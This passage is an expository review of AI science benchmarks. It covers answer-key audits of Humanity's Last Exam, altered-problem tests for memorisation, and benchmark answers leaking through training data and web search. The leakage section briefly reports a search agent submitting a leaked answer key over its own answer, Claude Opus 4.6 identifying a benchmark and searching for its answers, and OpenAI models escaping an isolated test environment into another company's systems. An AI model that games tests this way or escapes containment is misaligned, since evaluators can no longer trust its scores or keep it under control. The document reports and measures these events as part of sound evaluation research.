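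It is reasonable for a second expert to overrule the first after finding a relevant paper. Overruling is less convincing when the question's writer takes part in the discussion, as in the audit of 200 questions, because writers have a stake in their own answers. The organisers also argue that some questions draw on laboratory experience that the literature does not record. That may explain why a reviewer cannot confirm an answer, but it is a weaker defence of the answers FutureHouse counted, which published evidence contradicts.

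Even at the organisers' lower figure of 18%, a chemist who answers every question correctly scores only about 82%.

### HLE-Verified

The most extensive audit came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and tried to repair the faulty ones.

In the first stage, outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the written solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which showed where their answers disagreed most with the answer key. Alibaba's own reviewers weighed this evidence and passed 668 questions, accepting a question only if they found nothing wrong with either the problem or the answer.

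In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for each fixable question. The repairs had to preserve what the question was meant to test. A final reviewer chose or combined the teams' versions, producing 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues left the other 689 as "uncertain" and noted what kind of specialist could settle each one.

The 668 questions make up 27% of the exam, and the other 73% are not necessarily wrong. Some of the revised questions needed changes only to the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. Many of the uncertain questions come from subjects such as the humanities, where the auditors did not attempt repairs. Physics was also hard to judge. Of the physics questions that did not pass the first stage, the auditors accepted only 30% of the problem statements and marked most of the rest as uncertain. Researchers at Yale later re-graded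 the exam's physics questions separately.

Most of the answer faults the auditors found were plainly incorrect answers, which made up about 70% of answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. The rest were missing cases, vague wording and bad formatting.

One of the physics repairs concerns an exciton, an electron in a semiconductor bound to the positively charged gap it left behind. The original solution mixed up three different energies and gave a negative value for the material's "Rydberg energy", Ry*, which sets the strength of the binding and must be positive. For an exciton confined to a flat layer, the binding energy of level n is Ry*/(n − ½)². The lowest level has a binding energy of 2 eV, so the repaired version gives 0.5 eV for Ry* and 0.5/2.5² = 0.08 eV for the binding energy of the third level.

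Another repair is more debatable. The question concerns speculative decoding, in which a fast "draft" model proposes the next word and a slower "target" model accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is the target model's probability for the word divided by the draft model's, capped at 1. The solver had to predict the acceptance rate in a test of the program that uses one model in both roles. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips calculate the two sets of probabilities by different routines, which round slightly differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. But an engineer who runs the check on real hardware may well see the original answer, and the exam's organisers said they wanted this kind of hands-on knowledge.

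### How much the wrong keys lowered scores

Zhai and colleagues tested recent models on the text-only questions from the original and repaired exams, averaging five attempts at each question. Scores were an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the repaired exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose problem or answer had changed.

These two gains also give an estimate of how common the scoring faults were. If the repairs changed nothing else, the overall gain equals the gain on the repaired questions times their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the repaired questions, so the repaired questions were about 26% of the exam. The gains for most of the other models imply the same share. This figure includes questions with a faulty problem as well as those with a wrong answer key, but excludes any faulty questions among the uncertain ones.

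With that share, it is possible to calculate how each model scored on the questions that nobody changed:

| Model | Original exam | Repaired exam | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after | Unchanged questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
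| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The weaker models did much better on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and 24% on the unchanged ones. Adversarial filtering would produce this pattern, because an easy question could get into the exam only if its answer key was wrong. Once the auditors corrected the key, even a weaker model could get the question right.

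The auditors' method could produce the same pattern. They used models' answers to flag suspicious questions, and models could also suggest repairs. A wrong answer key was easier to notice when several models agreed on a different answer, so the auditors may have found more of the errors on questions that models can solve. A few repairs may also have replaced a correct but unusual answer with the one that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but does not remove it. The gain of 30 to 40 points is therefore probably larger than an audit without AI assistance would find.

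There is no sign that Alibaba's repairs favoured its own models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, less than most of its rivals.

The repairs changed the scores much more than the ranking. The seven models with published scores kept the same order, except that a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking became a 0.6-point lead for Claude. Some gaps shrank; Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 7.1 points on the original exam to 4.9 on the repaired one. The original HLE therefore ranked these models nearly as well as the repaired version, but Gemini's 40% score understated its success rate on expert questions by about eight points.

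Wrong answer keys also distort HLE's calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence in its answers departs from its actual accuracy. A model that gives a correct answer with 95% confidence looks badly overconfident if the key is wrong. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, so some of the overconfidence that researchers had measured with HLE came from errors in the exam.

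### Oganesson and the charge of trivia

Critics also say many HLE questions test obscure facts, which would make the exam a poor measure of reasoning even if every listed answer were right. Their best-known example, which FutureHouse used in its audit, is the question of which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson, element 118, though most chemists would say radon, a radioactive gas that occurs naturally in tiny amounts.

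Physicists in Russia first made oganesson in 2002, producing one or two atoms that decayed in about a millisecond. To reach the answer in the key, a solver has to count those atoms as part of the Earth's matter, although none existed on almost every day of that year. The solver also has to call oganesson a noble gas. It is in that column of the periodic table, but theorists predict that it would be solid and fairly reactive under ordinary conditions. FutureHouse pointed out that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

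None of these facts is obscure, and most of them are in an encyclopedia article on oganesson. The hard part is guessing that the writer wanted a trick answer. The answer "radon" arguably reflects a better understanding of the chemistry than the official answer does, but the filter would have marked it wrong and kept the question for that reason.

The hummingbird question is a fair test of specialist knowledge because it is precise and has a checkable answer, but answering it correctly is not evidence of reasoning. The exam's rules allowed such questions, so the reviewers did not make a mistake by accepting them.

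A few striking examples cannot show how common either kind is. For that, somebody has to sort the questions.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The organisers responded to the criticism with two new versions of the exam, including HLE-Rolling, a copy of the dataset that they can keep correcting and extending. The original 2,500 questions stay fixed, which lets readers compare a model from 2025 with one from 2026 but preserves the known errors. Scores on HLE-Rolling are comparable only if both models took the same edition.

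HLE-Diamond is a smaller exam of 1,000 questions. The organisers cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities, then divided the result into 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these numbers but no rule for telling the two kinds apart. The rule matters because a question that requires both knowledge of an unusual reaction and five steps of working could go in either half. The organisers chose the equal split, so it does not show what proportion of the original exam tested knowledge.

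On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index. The models answer without tools, so they cannot search the web, and they get one attempt at each question. GPT-5.6 Luna grades the responses. The leading scores at the launch were:

| Model | Whole exam | Reasoning half | Knowledge half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
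| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | | |

The firm's announcement gave separate results for only the top two models. They tie on the reasoning questions, so Claude Opus 5.5's overall lead comes entirely from its 8-point lead on the knowledge questions. With 500 questions in each half, that gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Two models are too few to show whether the halves generally rank models differently, but Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same way, which suggests that large reversals would be uncommon.

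The knowledge half is harder for both models. Claude Opus 5.5 missed about 110 reasoning questions and 210 knowledge questions, so about two thirds of the points it could still gain are for knowledge. A later model could raise its overall score by ten points just by recalling more facts. The score on the reasoning half is therefore better evidence of reasoning than the overall HLE-Diamond score, though it doesn't rule out recall or pattern-matching.

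These scores are not comparable with the older ones because Artificial Analysis previously used the 2,158 HLE questions without images, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. Models that cannot process images receive only the text of those questions but are still graded on all 1,000, which puts them at a disadvantage that has little to do with science. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, the highest among models whose developers publish or plan to publish the weights.

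## Altered problems: testing whether a model reasons or recognises

An altered-problem experiment scores a model on known problems and then on changed versions of them. If the model was remembering answers, its score should fall on the changed versions. The test works even when researchers can't inspect everything the model learned from, which is usually the case.

The meaning of a drop in score depends on how the problem was changed. If only the numbers or names are new, the method that solves the original still works. A new condition can make that method give a wrong answer.

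### The 45-degree launch

A familiar physics problem is to find the launch angle that makes a ball land as far away as possible. On flat ground, without air resistance, the answer is 45 degrees, and the ball travels a distance v²/g, where v is the launch speed. At 10 m/s, with g rounded to 10 m/s², that is 10 m.

The answer changes if the ball starts at a height h above the ground. It then lands at speed w = √(v² + 2gh), whatever the launch angle, because the fall always adds the same energy. If α is the angle between the ball's directions of motion at launch and at landing, the range R satisfies

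gR = vw sin α

because both sides equal the horizontal speed times the change in vertical speed. The range is therefore greatest when the two directions are at right angles. The horizontal speed is the same at both ends of the flight, which for perpendicular directions means v cos θ = w sin θ, where θ is the launch angle. So

tan θ = v/√(v² + 2gh)

If the ball is launched at 10 m/s from a height of h = 15 m, and g is 10 m/s², its landing speed w is 20 m/s. Then tan θ is 10/20, so the best launch angle is about 26.6 degrees. At that angle the ball travels 20 m, compared with 18.2 m at 45 degrees. A model that recognises the textbook problem and overlooks the height answers 45 degrees.

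| Version | Best angle | Greatest distance | Distance from v²/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, 10 m/s | 45° | 10 m | 10 m |
| Flat ground, 12 m/s | 45° | 14.4 m | 14.4 m |
| 15 m above the ground, 10 m/s | 26.6° | 20 m | 10 m |

The change in the second row leaves the method the same. Asking for the angle would test nothing, because the answer is still 45 degrees. If the question asks for the distance, a model that remembers "10 m" will fail, while one that remembers v²/g will succeed. A lower score after this kind of change suggests that the model was remembering answers, but an unchanged score shows only that it can apply the formula, which it may have memorised.

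The standard method doesn't work for the problem in the third row, so that problem can also catch a model that memorised the formula. But textbooks also give the formula for a raised launch, so a model could recall it instead of deriving it. Wrong answers can also have different causes. A model that answers 45 degrees has probably matched the familiar problem, but one that answers 31 degrees may have noticed the height and then made an algebra mistake.

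### New numbers and new names

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) alters 100 problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. It renames the variables and rewords the text, and in 37 problems it also changes the constants. One problem asks how many points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The altered version replaces 2011 with 4680, which changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398. Both answers equal 5N − 2, where N is the largest coordinate, so a model that remembers the solution only has to substitute the new number.

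OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the comparison, scored lower on the altered problems than on the originals. The drop is given as 19.6 points in the paper's abstract and 17% in its results section, so the exact size is unclear. In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, Gulati and colleagues deliberately trained a model on the original problems. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on those problems, but only from 12% to 33% on the altered versions. The comparison can therefore detect memorisation, at least when it is heavy.

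Those results no longer hold for newer models, whose scores barely change when problems are altered in these ways. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces AtmosCoder-Bench, a benchmark built from 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. Every problem has five paraphrases, and 346 of the problems also have five versions with new numbers. Each model had to write a short program, and the grader checked the program's output.

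None of the 16 model configurations scored significantly differently on the altered versions. The uncertainty was typically about two points either way, so a small advantage from familiarity could have gone unnoticed. On 12 problems, at least two models sometimes gave the original answer even though the numbers had changed. This is a clear sign of recall, but it affected too few problems to change the scores much.

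The *VeRA* study found much the same with rewritten GPQA questions. Remembered answers do not seem to explain the high scores on these textbook and multiple-choice problems, though remembered methods still could.

### When every variant has to be right

Some experiments change the scoring rule along with the problem. In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) put new numbers into 100 physics problems and reported an average drop of 22.5 points across 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models often rely on superficial pattern-matching.

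However, a model earned credit for an altered problem only if it solved every variant, and the released set has three variants of each problem. A model that solves any one variant 75% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all three 42% of the time (0.75³). Errors are not fully independent in practice, because a model that lacks the physics will fail every variant, so the expected score without any memorisation is between 42% and 75%. Gemini's 53% is within that range. The average score on single variants would have shown whether memorisation played a part, but the paper does not report it.

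The same arithmetic helps explain a result from Google DeepMind. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, arranged in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of single prompts correctly. When a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly, the five models' average fell to 85.8%.

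If a model had a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all four prompts right in 0.97⁴ of the families, or 89%. Most of the drop among the top models therefore comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. Kelly and colleagues reasonably present the result as a measure of reliability. The 86% matters more than the 97% to a user who needs the same kind of task done correctly every time.

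This benchmark is weak evidence about scientific reasoning. Most people find the tasks easy, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The designers also built each family around a prompt that at least one of five trial models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the set over-represents known model weaknesses.

### Changes that defeat the usual method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of change on the same 279 problems from American school mathematics competitions. Annotators reworded each problem as little as possible to make two versions, one that the original method still solves and one that it does not.

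| Model | Original | Method kept | Method defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table, and the task is to find the chance that three people picked at random are in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible trios are, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three are picked in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must therefore be in the middle, which cuts the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 10 of 20 attempts, and in three of those it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

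Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to applying techniques where they no longer worked. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share was about 25%. These are rough estimates from small samples, but they suggest that most of the errors were ordinary mistakes on harder problems.

Showing large models the original problem and its solution beforehand helped them solve many altered problems they had previously failed, but it also led them to fail many they had previously solved. The worked solution provided useful knowledge but also encouraged imitation. The net gain was mostly under five points.

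Ran and colleagues added 67 "traps" of this kind to AtmosCoder-Bench. In one, two balls 4 cm across lie on a frictionless plane at 43° north, with their centres 8 cm apart. Someone pushes them straight at each other at equal speed, and the Earth's rotation bends each path to the right. The solver must find the speed at which the balls just miss each other.

The textbook method assumes that the paths are nearly straight. On that assumption, a ball that travels a distance x at speed v drifts sideways by fx²/(2v), where f, the strength of the rotation effect, is about 9.95 × 10⁻⁵ per second at this latitude. Each ball must drift 2 cm, its own radius, over the 4 cm to the midpoint. This gives v = f × 4 cm, or about 3.98 × 10⁻⁶ m/s.

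At such low speeds the paths are far from straight. Each ball moves around a circle of radius r = v/f, and the centre of that circle is √(r² + 4²) cm from the midpoint. The ball's closest approach to the midpoint is therefore √(r² + 4²) − r, which must equal 2 cm. That gives r = 3 cm and a speed of 2.98 × 10⁻⁶ m/s. At the textbook speed r is 4 cm, the closest approach is only 1.7 cm and the balls collide. Seven of the nine configurations tested gave the textbook value at least once, in 18 of 27 runs overall.

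Across all traps whose original problem the model had solved, failure rates ranged from 36% for the weakest configuration to 3% for the strongest. The 3% may reflect only ordinary slips in a long set of calculations. But the design also favoured the strongest models. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and the set included only traps that a frontier model could solve. Ran and colleagues therefore treat the small gap for the strongest models as a lower bound.

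### A formula outside its range

The most informative recent experiment, from the same group, is *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It uses 72 cases, mostly from atmospheric science, in which a standard formula works only under certain conditions.

One case concerns the extra heat that carbon dioxide traps, in watts per square metre. The usual formula is 5.35 ln(C/C₀), where C is the concentration and C₀ is the starting level. For small changes, the straight line 5.35 (C − C₀)/C₀ is nearly as accurate. When the concentration rises from 280 to 290 parts per million, both give 0.19. When it doubles from 280 to 560, the straight line gives 5.35 and the logarithm gives 3.71.

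Each case came in four versions:

- the standard formula holds;
- one changed quantity makes it fail;
- it fails, and one added sentence states the correct formula;
- it fails, and one added sentence warns of this without giving a replacement.

In 16 configurations of openly available models, accuracy was 13 to 57 points lower on problems where the standard formula failed than on problems where it held. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 lost 12 to 32 points with their reasoning mode switched off. Switching reasoning on did not reliably help the open models. Gemma 4 31B still lost 13 points and Qwen3.5-27B lost 22.

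Frontier models that reason before answering did much better on a related test. On 46 textbook problems with one changed condition, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 97 to 99% with reasoning on. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 57%. Ran and colleagues did not test either model in reasoning mode on the 72 matched cases, which rely on less common formulas. The large drops therefore come from smaller models and models answering without extended reasoning, and may be weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

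### Is the altered version just harder?

A lower score on an altered problem is weak evidence that a model was recognising the original rather than reasoning if more people would also fail the altered version. This objection clearly applies to *MATH-Perturb*, whose annotators aimed for problems that need more advanced skills. They often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error.

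The most direct control is to test people on both the original and altered problems, with each person seeing only one version of a given problem, because solving the first would help or mislead them on the second. The drop in people's scores then provides an estimate of the added difficulty. If experts had lost 10 points on the *MATH-Perturb* problems, only about six of the 16 points o1-mini lost would need another explanation. Huang and colleagues had no such scores, so it is unknown how much of the 16-point drop came from added difficulty and how much from applying a familiar method where it no longer works.

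Ran and colleagues used a simpler control in the four-version experiment. They added a sentence stating the correct formula and left the rest of the text and the arithmetic unchanged. If awkward wording or a longer calculation had caused the failures, the failures should have persisted. Instead, accuracy ranged from 8 points below to 14 points above its level on the ordinary version, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the right formula.

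That still leaves two possibilities. A model may not detect that the standard formula fails, or it may not be able to produce the replacement. The bare warning recovered at most 8.4 points, which suggests that detecting the failure was not enough. With reasoning off, DeepSeek V4 Flash even used the standard formula after labelling it invalid. The formula's value accounted for 53% of its wrong answers when it had labelled the formula invalid and 52% when it had labelled it valid.

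A further test on 17 of the cases separates having the right formula from choosing it. DeepSeek solved 23% of the problems unaided, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% when the prompt contained only the right formula. Access to the formula added 31 points, and being told which one to use added another 43, though some of that second gain may come from a shorter prompt with fewer distractions.

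The wrong answers are another control. A problem that is merely harder should produce scattered errors, whereas using a method where it doesn't apply produces one predictable value. That value was calculated in advance for both the traps and the four-version experiment. In the four-version experiment, 32 to 69% of the open models' wrong answers were within 2% of it.

Any edit might lower a model's score, even if the original method still works. To check this, Ran and colleagues compared problems where a new condition broke the method with problems where a new detail left it usable. On a first set of 38 method-breaking problems, scores fell 11.1 points more, with a 95% interval that just included zero. On a second set of 54, the extra drop was 12.7 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 21.3. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

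New problems can also contain errors. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of the physics problems Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for it had ambiguous wording or faulty reference solutions. In a set of altered problems, such errors would add to the drop in score. For *MATH-Perturb*, a second annotator checked every answer, and the team re-examined each problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. AtmosCoder-Bench calculated its new answers by running a verified program on the new numbers, and left 90 problems without numerical variants because new values could have made them ill-posed.

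### Building the alteration into a benchmark

A benchmark can consist entirely of altered problems. Abram describes two ways to write them, with examples from quantum physics.

A constraint-modified problem adds an unusual restriction to a familiar task. For the ball on flat ground, the restriction could be a roof 1.25 m above the launch point. At 10 m/s, the ball stays under the roof only if its upward speed is at most 5 m/s, so the best angle is 30 degrees. The designer has to check that the restriction changes the answer. Under a 3 m roof, the textbook answer of 45 degrees is still correct, because the ball rises only 2.5 m.

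Quantum computers have natural restrictions of this kind. On a real chip, each qubit (the quantum version of a bit) can usually interact only with certain neighbours, and error rates vary from one connection to the next. A benchmark designer can assign those rates at random and ask for the best way to run a calculation on that chip. Published solutions for an ideal machine will help, but none will fit exactly.

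Many contributors to *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of theoretical-physics problems, similarly changed parameters in a calculation from their own recent research papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A solver who finds the paper must still understand, reconstruct and adapt the calculation.

A planted-structure problem starts from the answer. The designer picks a system with a known solution and then disguises it. A very small example is a quantum system with two energy levels, +5 and −5. In its simplest form its matrix has 5 and −5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Describing the same system in rotated coordinates can turn the matrix into

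| | |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | −4 |

The energies are still ±√(4² + 3²) = ±5, but they are no longer visible. A computer finds them instantly for a matrix this small, but each added qubit doubles the number of rows and columns, so brute force fails for a large system and the solver has to find the hidden simple structure. Abram suggests disguising a model whose phases physicists already know and asking where it changes from one phase to another.

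Both methods give the designer a known or checkable answer and a way to adjust the difficulty, such as the number of qubits. Neither guarantees that the model reasons, because problems from one generator resemble each other and a model can learn that type of problem. Ran and colleagues saw a possible case of this when they trained small models on their templates. One template required subtracting the weight of liquid water when calculating how strongly a cloud rises. Every model trained on it reached 100% on versions with new numbers, but only 1 of 22 trained models solved a separately written textbook problem about a thunderstorm that needs the same correction.

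## Answers that leak through training data and web search

A drop in score on altered problems can show that a model relied on having seen a test, but not how the model saw it. Test questions and answers reach AI systems through training data and web search.

Benchmark answers can leak through a model's training data, which can include the benchmark's own files, a paper that prints sample questions, or a forum where people discuss them. Answers can also leak during the test if the model is an agent, meaning it uses tools such as web search over many steps. An agent can search for a question and find a published copy of the benchmark with the answer beside it. It can also find pages too new to be in its training data because they appeared after its training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting text.

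### Scale AI's experiment with search agents

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind HLE, measured leaks through web search. They ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on HLE, the full GPQA set and SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They logged the address of every page the agents retrieved, and a short program flagged a question if any address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Third parties had uploaded copies of the tests, with answers, to Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets.

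The program flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions for each of the three agents. On SimpleQA, it flagged 1.0 to 1.2% of questions. On GPQA, where the agents tried every question four times, it flagged 1.9 to 4.2% of attempts. In one HLE log, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the listed answer, and submitted the listed one.

On HLE, the agents did better on the flagged questions than on the rest, by more than 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 points for Sonar Deep Research. The flagged questions may have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which a difference in difficulty cannot explain because the questions were identical.

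If the fall was about 15 percentage points, the Hugging Face copies added only half a point to a whole HLE score (15 points on 3.4% of the questions), though the gaps between closely ranked models can be little larger. OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini on HLE by 2.2 points at the time.

The true effect may be larger, because the program could detect copies on only one website. To check for leaks from other sites, Han and colleagues restricted the agents to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. Some of the lost points probably came from copies and discussions of the test on other sites, but pages written after the release can also contain legitimate new information. The date filter was also imperfect, because some pages have no date.

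GPQA scores hardly changed under any restriction, even with search switched off. Without web access, these models could answer most of the questions that non-experts could not answer with the whole web available.

The leak rate also depends on the agent. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

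### Checking what the pages contained

Matching addresses is a crude test because a page whose address names a benchmark may not contain the answer, and the answer can appear at any address. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the content of the pages for questions from six medical benchmarks. A program measured how much of a question's exact wording appeared on each page, and an AI judge decided whether the page gave the answer. On a benchmark where people had also labelled the leaks, the judge found 83% of them, with no false positives.

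Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, the main agent tested, found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. It found explicit answers to three of 149 medical questions from HLE. Exam-preparation sites and forums have had years to copy the older questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, another old set. Tongyi did so for fewer than 3% of the MedQA questions, so one agent's leak rate doesn't reliably predict another's.

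Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on the HLE questions, but this estimate is weaker than Scale AI's. The 4% figure matches the gap between Tongyi's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on the 77 for which no search turned up a suspicious address (20.8%). Those 77 questions may be harder than the other 72. On MedQA and MedMCQA, Tongyi did worse when a suspicious address turned up, possibly because it searches for longer when a question is hard. The HLE sample is also small. Accuracy on the 72 questions was about 8 points higher than on the 77, with a standard error of about 7.

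### Blocklists and transcript checks

AI developers now check for such leaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the company's tests of that model, describes the precautions Anthropic took when running HLE with web search. A blocklist stopped the model from searching or opening certain sites. Anthropic also used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to review every transcript and flag those in which Claude Opus 4.6 might have found an answer on a page about HLE. Staff then read the flagged transcripts and marked the answer wrong in each confirmed case.

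Later in February 2026, an improved version of the checks caught three cases that the first round had missed, and Anthropic lowered the HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

In March Anthropic corrected its results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require web search. The improved check had flagged 11 problems in a run where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those problems. The agents still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong, as Anthropic does with confirmed cases on HLE, would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. That stricter rule can understate a model's ability, because a model that finds a leaked answer may not have needed it.

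*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that nine of the 11 cases came from ordinary leaks in places such as papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In the other two, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers, which a list of known leaking pages does little to prevent.

Anthropic used the same combination for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing the transcripts. The model scored 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution, according to a summary of its results. The checks make it less likely that copied answers produced the eight-point gain, but they cannot rule it out, because a reviewer may not recognise a leak on an unfamiliar page. Anthropic also included its HLE blocklist in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so other testers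 can see what it blocked.

Cutting off internet access is a stronger precaution, but it prevents testers from measuring how well a model does research online. It can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into another company's systems. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, note that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. They argue that a benchmark's designers can never certify it as free of search-time leaks, because a leak depends on the model, its tools and the particular run. Whoever publishes a score would have to report the precautions alongside it.

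### Looking for leaks in training data

If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test questions. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* does this for several open collections of text. For models with undisclosed data, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead. It checked six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that between 1% and 47% of the questions had leaked, depending on the benchmark. Models generally did better on the leaked questions from ARC and HellaSwag, but leaks made little difference on MMLU.

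This method cannot find copies in data that a developer bought or collected privately, and it misses reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark after training on paraphrased test questions that would have passed a text-matching filter.

Some benchmark designers put a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can remove any document containing it before they train a model. The string also lets people without access to the training data look for leaks. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on text that included it, although that text may have been a page about the benchmark rather than the test itself.

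Marker strings work only if every copy keeps them and developers choose to filter for them. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face from which third parties had removed the string. Both benchmarks require users to request access to the official files, but this did not prevent the copies.

A completion test gives the model the first half of a question and asks it to continue. If the model reproduces a long and unusual second half word for word, it has almost certainly seen the question. The medical study *From Small to Large* used this idea. Reproducing a short or formulaic question is weaker evidence, since a model can guess how "A block of mass m slides down a frictionless" continues. Failing the test is even weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the question, because a model can retain the answer without being able to recite the question's text. Angulo and colleagues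 point out that questioning a closed model can never establish that a test was absent from its training data. A model that can recite a question also may not know the answer.

*AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions from facts that changed at known times and sorts them into periods before and after a model's training cutoff. A sharp drop in accuracy at the cutoff suggests that the model was relying on what it had seen in training.

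A model may also score lower on questions from after its training cutoff because those questions are harder. For example, a model might score 60% on questions from before its cutoff and 45% on questions from after it. A second model whose training data cover both periods can serve as a control. If it scores about the same on both sets, the later questions are probably no harder, and most of the first model's 15-point drop comes from not having seen the later material. If the second model also drops 15 points, difficulty is the better explanation. Neither result can show whether a model benefits from having seen the test itself or only the facts behind it.

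Dates can show that a model might have seen a test's answers in training, but not whether this raised its score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The contest took place in February 2025, and the model's training data includes web pages from as late as May 2025. Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated the score, but a model this strong might have solved nearly all the problems anyway.

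Researchers can also compare scores on a benchmark's public questions with scores on private ones. A model that has memorised the public questions should do worse on the private set if the two sets are equally hard. Artificial Analysis tried to match the difficulty of the two sets for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, by adjusting a new public sample until models' accuracy and error rates matched those on the private questions. If a later model does clearly better on the public sample, leaked questions are a plausible cause. The comparison can't detect anything that helps equally on both sets, such as training on similar questions.

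### What a private set keeps out

Benchmark designers increasingly respond to leaks by withholding the questions or the answers. Since 27 October 2026, tests with private test sets or withheld answers have made up 60% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by weight, up from 40% in September. Only part of that 60% is science. A private selection from CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems with withheld answers, accounts for 10 percentage points, and coding, office work and factual knowledge make up most of the rest.

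Angulo and colleagues argue that a private set closes only one of five routes by which answer-related information can reach a model. It keeps the test questions themselves out of the training data. Four other routes stay open:

- The model may have read the source of a question. A private question about a patient's genetic disorder offers little protection if its writer took the case from a published report.
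- The answer may have become public later. A question may ask a model to predict which gene causes a disease, using evidence from 2020, when its training data include the discovery of that gene in 2023.
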